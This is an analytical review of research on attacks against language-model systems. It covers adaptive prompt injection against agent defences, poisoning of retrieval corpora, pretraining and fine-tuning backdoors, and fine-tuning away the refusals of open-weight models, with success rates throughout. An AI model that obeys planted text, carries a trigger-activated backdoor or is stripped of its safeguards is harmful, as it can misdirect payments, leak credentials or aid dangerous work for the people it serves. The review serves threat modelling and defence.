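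The table compares this attack with a fixed one, which uses AgentDojo's standard hand-written text against every defence. The figures cover 389 combinations of user task and attacker goal in banking, Slack and travel. PIGuard, DataFilter and ProtectAI screen the text an agent reads, while DRIFT and CaMeL restrict what the agent can do.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini, fixed / adaptive | Gemini 2.5 Flash, fixed / adaptive | Claude Haiku 4.5, fixed / adaptive |
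|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% / 52.4% | 50.4% / 34.7% | 0.3% / 1.8% |
| PIGuard | 0% / 28.0% | 0% / 4.6% | 0% / 0.8% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% / 33.4% | 14.4% / 26.5% | 0% / 1.5% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% / 15.4% | 4.6% / 6.4% | 2.8% / 1.3% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% / 6.4% | 3.9% / 9.0% | 0.3% / 1.5% |
| CaMeL | 0% / 0% | 0.3% / 0.3% | 0.3% / 0.5% |

The clearest case is PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, where the fixed attack never worked and the adaptive one succeeded in 28% of cases. PIGuard detected text that looked like a command, so the adaptive attack used text that resembled ordinary data, such as a bill. The adaptive attack did no better than the fixed one against CaMeL, because CaMeL controls where the details of an action may come from and doesn't try to recognise malicious text. With CaMeL, however, GPT-4o-mini completed only 26% of ordinary tasks, compared with 67% without a defence and 44% with PIGuard.

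In some cells, the adaptive attack does worse than the fixed one. This is possible because Ma and colleagues required the adaptive attack to produce new text rather than reuse the fixed text, so that they could measure what adaptation adds. A real attacker would use whichever text worked better on each target, so the larger number in each cell is the better estimate, though it is still a little low.

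Nasr and colleagues, whose attacker saw the detector's confidence scores, broke PIGuard in 71% of cases. The difference between this and Ma and colleagues' 28% can't be attributed to access alone, because the target models and the amount of search also differed. Ma and colleagues tested the effect of access more directly by telling their attacker why each attempt had failed and how confident PIGuard had been. The success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. Once the attacker knew that the detector had blocked an attempt, it concentrated on getting past the detector and wrote text that no longer persuaded the agent. The extra information made this particular search less effective, but an attacker could have ignored it.

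Other changes to the attacker's position had modest effects. Allowing 12 rounds instead of 6 raised the rate from 28.0% to 30.8%. Telling the attacker which user requests had led to success and letting it tailor the text to each raised the rate on travel tasks from 8.6% to 15.7%.

The wording of the user's request made a larger difference. Ma and colleagues separated requests that specify the action and all its details from requests that leave the action to outside content, such as an instruction to do everything on a to-do list. On GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17% of the fully specified cases and 54% of the open-ended ones. Only four of the 57 user tasks were open-ended, so the 54% figure is uncertain, but the pattern also appeared in two of the three task sets in a second benchmark. An employee who tells the email assistant to "deal with whatever came in this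 morning" may therefore expose it to attack more than a change in the attacker's access would.

The choice of target model mattered at least as much as the defence. Without a defence, the adaptive attack succeeded in under 2% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 8.7% on GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 52% on the much older GPT-4o-mini. Newer models are still at risk, however. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro with PIGuard, the fixed attack always failed, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 8.2% of cases.

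This attacker is still better placed than many real ones. For each round, a real attacker has to get the text in front of the same agent again, across a range of user requests, and a company that notices the first stolen payment may block the attacker's access before the second round. For some goals, the attacker also gets no feedback. For example, an attacker who wants the agent to delete a file on a private drive may never learn whether it did.

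### What a planted document has to survive

In the email example, a planted document gives a false account number for a supplier. Suppose a former employee of the supplier puts the document into a folder that the assistant searches. The false number has to get through four steps before it reaches an employee.

1. **Ingestion.** The system has to collect the document and convert it to text. This depends on who can write to the folder, and on any checks the company makes before it indexes a file.
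2. **Splitting into chunks.** Most systems cut documents into short pieces, called chunks, and store each one separately. The cut may fall in the middle of the false claim, leaving the supplier's name in one chunk and the number in the next. The attacker usually doesn't know how long the chunks are.
3. **Ranking.** When an employee asks a question, the system scores every chunk by how closely it matches. It may count shared words or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It then keeps only the few best matches. The planted chunk competes with genuine ones, and the attacker has to anticipate how the employee will phrase the question.
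4. **Influence on the answer.** The model reads the selected chunks, which may include a real invoice with the correct number, and has to prefer the false one.

The overall chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(ingested) × P(retrieved, if ingested) × P(false answer, if retrieved)

Splitting affects the second and third factors, because a fragment may rank lower and may contain too little of the claim to change the answer. In experiments on corpus poisoning, researchers generally put the document into the corpus themselves, which sets the first factor, the chance that it gets in, to one. If an attack works 88% of the time once its document is in the corpus, but only one such document in ten would get in, the attacker's overall chance of success is 8.8%.

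### Poisoning a realistic retrieval system

*Confundo* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) argues that earlier tests made the middle steps too easy. Many used documents too short to need splitting and assumed that the user would ask the exact question the attacker had prepared for. Published attacks had high reported success rates under those conditions. The researchers tested four of these attacks on a system that splits documents into chunks of 128 tokens and gives the model the three best matches. They chose these settings because they gave the most accurate answers without an attack. On questions about the Harry Potter books, with Llama 3 8B writing the answers, the best of the four attacks succeeded in 54% of cases even when the user's wording matched exactly. When the user rephrased the question, the earlier attacks' success rates fell by a further 40 to 50%.

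Confundo is an attack trained for these conditions. The attacker can't query the target system and knows nothing about its components, but chooses which questions to target and can get a document into the corpus. A small language model learns to write a planted passage of about 30 words. Training rewards passages that rank highly, change the answer, read naturally, and still work when they are randomly cut or the question is reworded.

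On the same Harry Potter questions, Confundo succeeded 88% of the time, and rephrasing reduced its success by only 7%. An experiment that removed one part of the training at a time gives a better idea of how much preparing for realistic conditions contributed, because the rest of the attack stayed the same.

| Version of the attack | Planted text retrieved | Success with Qwen3 8B | Success with Llama 3 8B |
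|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| Without training for a realistic pipeline | 91% | 62% | 59% |

Without that part of the training, the system still retrieved the planted text nine times out of ten. But once retrieved, the text changed the answer only about two-thirds of the time (59 ÷ 91, or 65%, for Llama), compared with 88% for the full version. Most of the loss therefore came after retrieval, probably because the chunk that reached the model contained only part of the false claim. A test that measured only retrieval would have missed this.

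The main tests are somewhat easier for the attacker than the stated assumptions imply. The target system finds chunks with one of the three embedding models used to train the attack, so the attacker had in effect guessed that component correctly. This probably didn't matter much, since other retrievers also returned the planted text almost every time, including one that only counts words. The attack's success rate stayed between 86 and 92% when other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the answers.

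Some earlier attacks worked better with longer chunks, which are less likely to split the planted text. Confundo worked slightly worse with them, because its short passage made up a smaller part of each chunk. Chunk length, which the attackers cannot see, can therefore change which of two attacks looks more dangerous.

Ordinary defences helped only a little. When the system reworded both the user's question and the retrieved text before answering, Confundo's success rate fell from 88% to 73%. A second model that reordered the retrieved chunks by relevance reduced the success rate to 78%.

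The attacker's goal also matters. Hu and colleagues also trained versions to slant answers to controversial questions and to make the system give an answer unrelated to the correct one. The first raised the share of negative answers from 6% to 60% with Qwen3 8B, and the second raised the share of made-up answers from 6% to 98%. The tests used different questions, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but ruining an answer is presumably easier than controlling what replaces it.

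In one example, the attacker is a website's owner, who hides text in its pages so that companies that copy the site without permission can't use it to answer questions. Human visitors see no change. In a test on the homepage of a made-up academic, a system could answer 40 questions correctly before the text was added and only two afterwards. The assumption about the attacker's access needs no defending here, because the owner can write anything on the page and the company itself copies the text into its system.

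### What the attacker knows about the question

The tests with rephrased questions relax the assumption that the attacker knows the user's exact words. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compares the assumptions behind 12 earlier corpus-poisoning methods from ten papers. It distinguishes attackers who know the exact question, those who know its topic or have a set of typical questions, and those who have none of this information. The table counts the methods at each level and shows how many also need access to the retriever (the component that finds matching chunks), either to compute gradients from its weights or to see its output.

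| What the attacker knows about the question | Methods | Of these, methods that also need access to the retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 6 | 3 |
| Topic or typical questions | 5 | 4 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

Each of the 12 methods needs access to the retriever, knowledge of the user's question, or both. The four that need no access to the retriever all assume some knowledge of the question, and three of those need its exact wording. The one method that needs no knowledge of the question requires the retriever's weights and also uses other documents in the corpus. Three of the topic-level methods also require the attacker to insert a trigger into the user's question, which someone who can only plant a document can't do. Chen and colleagues chose the methods to show what their own attack improves on, so the table may not represent the whole field.

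One kind of access may make up for another. An attacker with the retriever's weights can calculate which text will rank highly for a range of questions, and so has less need to know exactly what the user will ask. An attacker without them can copy the expected question into the document, a crude method that works if the guess is right.

How realistic it is to assume that the attacker knows the question depends on the system. Nobody can predict every question that staff will ask a general assistant. But the former employee with the false account number needs to anticipate only one, and there are few ways to ask for a supplier's account number. If the company's software runs the same check on every invoice, the wording may never change, so an attacker would only have to learn it once. Confundo's attacker falls between the first two levels of the table, because they know what the user will ask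 but not the exact wording. Its trained model can also write passages for questions it never saw in training, though its success rate fell from 83% to 74% on a set of questions about news articles. That saves the attacker work, but they still have to specify each question they want to target.

In MIRAGE, an attack for the bottom level, the attacker plants a single document and knows nothing about the system, its corpus or its users' questions. They start from a real public document, such as a medical guideline, and choose a fact in it to falsify. A language model then generates questions that people with different interests might ask about the document. The attacker writes a false version that covers these questions and checks it with their own retrievers and language models. To keep the test fair, Chen and colleagues measured success only on questions from existing datasets that the attack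 had not used. They report that MIRAGE did better than earlier attacks on three collections of long, specialised documents. An attacker can therefore make up for some of the missing knowledge by guessing users' questions, at least when the target is a particular document whose readers ask predictable ones.

In both settings, realistic conditions lower the measured risk, and attacks adapted to those conditions restore part of it, though how much varies widely. Confundo's training for a realistic pipeline added 26 to 29 percentage points, while the adaptive attack on PIGuard added 28 points on GPT-4o-mini and less than one on Claude Haiku 4.5. A tester who makes the environment more realistic but keeps the old attacks will get a lower number without knowing whether the system is hard to attack or the attacks weren't adapted to it. For corpus poisoning, the remaining risk also depends on how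 often an outsider's document gets into the corpus, which these experiments leave out.

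## Experiments on attackers who can alter training data

A planted document can also take effect much earlier, if a developer collects it and trains a model on it. The document can then influence the model's answers without being in a retrieval corpus. Most training text is used in pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text gathered largely from the public web. Developers then fine-tune the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Few companies in the 2023 industry survey let outsiders access their training data, but many used public data or built on someone else's model.

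Researchers who test this attacker have to set how much of the training data the attacker controls. Some have stated the amount as a percentage of the data and others as a number of documents, and this choice determines whether larger models look safer.

### Percentages and numbers of documents

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) let the attacker control 0.1% of the pretraining data. Larger models usually train on more text, so an attacker with a fixed share of the data has to write more documents as models grow. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) instead fixed the number of poisoned documents.

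The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of them, spread across all four sizes, received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other half, all from the two smallest sizes, received half or twice that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents. The attacker could write anything in those documents but controlled nothing else.

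The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised the output's perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

For the largest model, the two ways of stating the attacker's access compare as follows:

0.1% × 260 billion tokens = 260 million poisoned tokens

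260 million ÷ 1,680 tokens per document ≈ 155,000 documents

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the data

The older assumption requires about 620 times as many documents as the experiment needed. The table repeats the calculation for the other sizes.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed to make up 0.1% | 250 documents as a share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
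| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

In these experiments, the largest model took about as much work to poison as the smallest. An analyst who assumes that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data would conclude that it takes 22 times as much. A developer who collects more of the web also gives the attacker more places to plant documents.

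"Near-constant" is a rough description. With only three quantities of poisoned documents tested, the threshold could be just over 100 for the smallest model and nearly 250 for the largest. An attacker would then need more than twice as many documents for the largest model, which is still far less than a 22-fold increase. The results during training reduce this uncertainty somewhat, because models of different sizes learned the backdoor after similar numbers of poisoned documents, most clearly in the runs with 500.

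In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open model, from a published checkpoint and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The model needed more poisoned samples when many were in the same batch (the group of examples it learns from in one step). Developers usually shuffle their data, which spreads out the poisoned samples and so helps the attacker.

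A percentage may still be the right unit for an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how corrupted training data affects a model's predictions on ordinary text. The damage roughly followed

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a vary with the model and the length of training. One plausible reason for the difference is that clean text constantly corrects general damage but almost never contains a backdoor's trigger. The experiments don't settle this, because they compared runs of equal length, in which a higher percentage also meant more poisoned text.

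### Poisoning the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are far smaller than pretraining datasets, and their examples often come from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the feasibility of such infiltration less than that of poisoning the web. In their main fine-tuning experiment, the backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

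They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older closed model that they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A backdoor that switched the model's answers to German needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. A formula the researchers fitted to these results implies that a hundredfold increase in data raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about a sixth.

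Settings that a contributor doesn't control made more difference. The learning rate determines how far each example shifts the weights, and the number of poisoned examples needed on GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 20 at the highest rate tested to 90 at the lowest. The order of the training examples also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards nearly removed the Llama backdoor. Poisoned examples had almost no effect when they came last and the learning rate had already fallen towards zero. A threat model that gives only the number of poisoned examples omits both the learning rate and the order.

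### Getting documents into the data

Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, so their result doesn't show how hard it would be for an outsider to insert 250 documents. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) had already examined that step for ten image datasets. Each user of these datasets downloads the images afresh from a list of web addresses, and some of the addresses were on expired domains that anyone could buy. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. The researchers bought a few domains to count visitors, served no images, and recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

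Some attacks needed to alter less than 0.01% of the training data. In a local copy of a dataset of 400 million images, researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%), all hosted on domains that an attacker could have bought for at most $1,000 in total. A model trained on the altered dataset misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time.

They also estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles in the copies that developers download, because the copies were made on a predictable schedule. They made no edits, and acknowledged that bans and edit limits would probably keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. But such limits work best against mass editing, and 250 articles are a tiny fraction of Wikipedia.

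Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used the domain attack on two of the datasets and found none. After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six datasets began publishing digital fingerprints that let users check whether an image has changed. But only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million images still online from one older dataset matched the originals exactly, so the check would also reject many harmless images that somebody had resized or re-encoded.

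Poisoned text must also survive the filters that developers apply. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would do so. They examined about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and substituted their own text for existing comments in the stored copies. They then ran the pages through the filters used for an open dataset. The estimate is a product of three factors:

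3.4% of pages have comments × 71.9% of comments survive text extraction × 5.5% of those pages pass the filters ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training data. But most of those pages have no comment section, and an attacker would skip them. About 4% of attempts on pages with comments succeed, so roughly 6,300 comments would be enough.

Neither number is a reliable estimate of what an attacker would need to create a backdoor. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, many of which may block automated comments, and commercial developers may filter their training data differently. The study's comments also averaged about 38 words, while the documents in the 2025 experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 pages with a short comment at the bottom may not have the same effect as 250 full documents.

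The content of the planted text also matters, because some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this rewriting removed the kind of gibberish Souly and colleagues used but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

### Harder goals and later training

The gibberish backdoor could make a model useless in certain conversations but couldn't steal anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that 250 documents may not be enough to teach a leading model to steal data. A backdoor planted in pretraining must also survive the developer's later training.

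Souly and colleagues tested the effects of later training only on the language-switching backdoor. Continued pretraining on clean text weakened it slowly. They then simulated safety training by fine-tuning the models to answer German questions in English. This nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, and 100 examples cut its success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. The simulation was fairly favourable to the defender because it taught the models the opposite of the planted behaviour, although the training examples did not include the trigger.

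*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a more dangerous attack, in which a trigger made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could add up to 0.1% of the pretraining data and knew nothing about the model or its later training. The researchers pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor survived this later training, which was clean and included general safety examples but none about the planted behaviour.

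| Parameters | Trigger that occurs naturally in the user's request | Rare trigger planted in text the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These rates count a test case as a success if the agent issued the malicious command in at least one of 32 tries. The natural trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, so the company's own staff will supply it. The rare trigger, which the attacker has to plant, worked far less often, so here the risk was higher under the assumption that required less of the attacker.

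The 0.1% in this experiment was about 500,000 short documents. In a single run with 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command in 1.4% of cases, compared with 20% in a matching run at the full 0.1%. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that had reliably produced gibberish, so the figure of 250 documents doesn't apply to this goal. But all three models trained on the same amount of text, so Hu and colleagues can't tell whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share. They also added the documents directly to the training data, without filtering.

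Hu and colleagues cite the 2025 experiments by Souly and colleagues as showing that poisoned behaviour survives later training, but Souly and colleagues found the opposite when they tested this. The two sets of results are compatible, because a backdoor may survive training on unrelated tasks but disappear when training directly contradicts it.

The effect of model size also varies between studies. The agent backdoor grew stronger with size, but Graf and colleagues, who poisoned models to favour one brand over another, found that larger models lost more of the bias during fine-tuning. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, their smallest model (65 million parameters) favoured the attacker's brand 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model did before fine-tuning, and 7.4 points more often afterwards. In their largest model (1.3 billion), the effect fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. All of these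 models are much smaller than leading commercial ones, so neither trend can be assumed to continue at that scale.

### Inserting a backdoor and making it last

For an outsider, the chance that a backdoor attack works on the deployed model is a product:

P(attack works) = P(poison gets into the data) × P(model learns the behaviour, if it gets in) × P(behaviour survives later training, if learned)

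The attacker also needs the trigger to appear in the model's input. Some of the best-known backdoor studies give the attacker control of the whole training run or of the finished model, and measure only whether the backdoor survives later training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave on a trigger, for example by writing code with security holes. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned privately before answering. Because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, the experiment didn't test whether an outsider could do so.

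In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the attacker fine-tunes a model that already refuses harmful requests and then distributes it. When the trigger was present, the altered Llama 3.1 8B complied with 98.6% of harmful requests before safety retraining and 98.1% after. With a conventional backdoor on the same model, retraining reduced compliance from 95.2% to zero.

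More retraining did remove the persistent backdoor, but it damaged the model:

| Passes through the safety retraining data | Attack success rate | Score on a test of knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 47.2% |
| 3 | 98.1% | 42.3% |
| 5 | 85.6% | 41.8% |
| 7 | 4.3% | 38.1% |

The choice of defence matters too. Zhang and colleagues also tested a publicly released 7-billion-parameter model with a backdoor in the style of *Sleeper Agents*. Safety retraining reduced the backdoor's success rate only from 93.2% to 92.0%, but two other defences, one of which deletes less important weights, reduced it to zero. On the same model, the persistent backdoor survived both of these defences, with success rates of about 90%.

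That persistence depended on Zhang and colleagues' change to the training objective, the formula that determines what the model is rewarded or penalised for. When they removed one part of the objective and kept the rest of the method, the backdoor initially worked in 96.2% of cases, but in none after safety retraining. Someone who can only post documents on the web can't change the developer's training objective, so the 98.1% figure doesn't apply to that attacker.

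The attacker could be a malicious model supplier. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies a developer who unknowingly builds a programming agent on a backdoored model. The supplier knows what kind of agent the developer is building but can't see their training data. The backdoor makes the agent send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker.

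| Model and backdoor | Before the developer's training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, ordinary | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion parameters, strengthened to last | – | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion parameters, ordinary | 100% | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion parameters, strengthened to last | – | 37% | 36% |

Each rate comes from 100 test cases, so differences of one or two points are not meaningful. The gap between the ordinary and strengthened backdoors is much larger. A developer who tested only the ordinary kind would expect fine-tuning to remove most of the danger, but a supplier who prepared for fine-tuning could preserve far more of it. Zhan and colleagues point out that real products are built by fine-tuning another supplier's model, including a programming model from Cursor that started from the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5.

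Readers who mistake a survival rate for the risk from outsiders can be wrong by a large factor. Suppose, to invent a number, that an outsider has a one-in-200 chance of getting a working backdoor into a company's pretrained model, and that a study reports 98% success after safety training. The chance that the attack works is

0.005 × 0.98 ≈ 0.5%

so a reader who took 98% as the risk would overstate it about 200 times. Even 0.5% may be too high, if the 98% came from an attacker who chose the training objective. But if the company that runs the email assistant downloads its model from a malicious supplier, the backdoor is there from the start. The 98% is then the relevant figure, provided that the supplier used a similar method and the company's retraining resembles the study's.

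## Experiments that give the tester the weights

A supplier who plants a backdoor has the model's weights, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight model. Researchers give testers the same access for two reasons. The first is to reproduce realistic attacks, since some attackers will be able to change the weights if the developer publishes them, sells fine-tuning as a service or has them stolen. The second is to search for failures more effectively, even if the public will only use the model through a chat window. A successful retraining attack directly measures a risk if attackers can retrain the model themselves, but otherwise it is only indirect evidence of what some undiscovered prompt might do.

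### Why refusal rates say little about a model anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated the potential for harm from how often the model refuses unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this tests the released version, while a determined attacker will use an altered one. Che and colleagues note that Meta's red-teaming of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release was not reported to include tampering.

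A refusal rate measures whether a model is willing to help, and says nothing about whether it can. If refusals are unrelated to how hard a request is, then

share of harmful requests answered usefully = (1 − refusal rate) × share the model is able to answer

Hypothetical model A refuses 99% of harmful requests but could answer 60% of them usefully if it didn't refuse. Model B refuses 70% and could answer 20% usefully. Through a chat window, A gives useful answers to 0.6% of harmful requests and B to 6%, so A looks ten times safer. After someone with the weights trains away the refusals, the rates rise to 60% and 20%, which makes A three times as dangerous as B.

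OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After Wallace and colleagues retrained it, it scored above 20%, their approximate baseline for human experts.

Refusal rates still matter to people who use a copy someone else hosts. If the company with the email assistant runs an unmodified open model, its staff will encounter the refusals that the developer measured.

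### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a risk assessment for open weights should cover the changes a malicious party could feasibly make. Before the release in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues took the role of such an attacker. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's own training software.

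The researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate to nearly 0% and left its general abilities intact. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking.

For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss on specialist questions and gave it a web browser. They compared it with a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model from 2025, that doesn't refuse requests. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it matched o3 on average and beat the open-weight model DeepSeek R1, which also had browsing, by about three to five points. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

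OpenAI chose o3 for comparison because it had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, which in biology is the level at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained gpt-oss was also below "High" in both biology and hacking.

In the hacking experiment, the researchers trained the model on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, but its improvement on the hardest ones was within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any task without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly and giving up on promising approaches.

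Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. They think that many tries would be feasible for a well-resourced attacker who searches published code in private, but would probably deter one who wants to stay unnoticed on a live system.

Few real attackers could match OpenAI's training software, which makes this a demanding test. But people who download a model have advantages that the testers lacked. They can keep trying for years, use better tools as they appear, and train the model on the biology texts that OpenAI filtered out. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that simple tools, small datasets and the lack of further pretraining may have lowered their scores.

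Their comparison with other open models errs in the opposite direction. Because they did not retrain those models, they underestimated what an attacker could already get elsewhere and probably overestimated what gpt-oss would add. They also warn against judging a release only by the risk it adds, since a series of open models can reach a dangerous level even if each is only slightly more capable than the last.

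### Searching for the most effective tampering

OpenAI's study put a large budget into one model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) covered 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters and nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and attack, it tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most harmful result, because a defence can look strong against one set of training settings and fail against another. According to a review it cites, developers of tampering defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have found that the best defences withstand only several hundred.

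The researchers measured harm on a scale from 0 to 1 that rates whether an answer complies and how specific and convincing it is. The score is an average of answer quality, so 0.8 does not mean that 80% of attempts succeeded. They also rejected any altered model whose score on a general knowledge and reasoning test had fallen by more than a tenth. Without this rule, they would have counted models that comply with everything but are too damaged to be useful. One 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 59% to 18% on the general test when they maximised harmfulness alone.

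Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. In smaller trials on two larger models, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 and Qwen3 32B reached 0.88, so the larger models were no better protected. Even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more compliant, so a company could weaken its own assistant's safeguards by accident.

The seven defences that Hossain and colleagues applied to three models made little difference. Four of them left the average score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. In a published model defended with TAR, which trains against simulated tampering, the worst score was 0.12 lower, but the model's score on the general test had already fallen from about 45% to 18% before anyone attacked it.

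Some of these defences had been designed for weaker attackers, so the researchers also tested an attacker limited to 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. Tuning the settings of a defence called Booster against this attacker lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama 3 8B. Against the full-strength attack, every version of the two defences they tuned scored at least 0.82. Booster's inventors and its critics could therefore both report accurate results on Qwen3 8B and still reach opposite conclusions, because they assumed different attackers.

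### Fine-tuning services

The restricted attacker is closer to a customer of a fine-tuning service than to someone who downloads a model. The service provider can screen the uploaded examples, adjust the training and repair the model afterwards. Nobody can impose these controls on a downloaded copy, so any protection has to be built into the weights before release.

The controls are imperfect. Che and colleagues recount that researchers jailbroke GPT-3.5 in 2023 by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples. Providers now screen uploads, but Hossain and colleagues describe attacks that get past screening by mixing a small share of harmful data into ordinary data or by disguising what the examples train the model to do.

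Hossain and colleagues ran several of these attacks but used only harmful data, because nobody screens the data a downloader uses. Their scores are therefore realistic for open weights but probably too high for a fine-tuning service. Trying 40 combinations of settings through a service would also require 40 paid training jobs, any of which the provider could inspect. Some tampering, such as altering a model's activations while it runs, isn't possible through an ordinary fine-tuning service.

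### Removing knowledge from the training data

If attackers can remove refusals so easily, a developer might instead try to release a model that lacks dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by filtering texts related to biological threats out of the pretraining data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, then attacked them by fine-tuning on text about the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models with earlier defences had withstood. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

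That is a far better result than any defence achieved in *TamperBench*, but the attacker had a small budget. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the largest attack needed about

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations

A chip that performs 10^14 useful operations a second would finish in about a day and a half. The main obstacle for such an attacker is assembling the text. The experiment doesn't show how well a filtered model would resist OpenAI's million-dollar attacker.

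O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. An attacker who already has the right documents may not need to change the weights. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of their retrained model's improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the web browser, so an evaluation of a filtered model without browsing could miss much of the risk.

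OpenAI's own, milder filtering had no visible effect. The company had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities and no such reduction, after training both not to refuse. The two did about equally well on biology. Halving a dataset probably leaves most of its facts in place, because the same facts appear in many documents.

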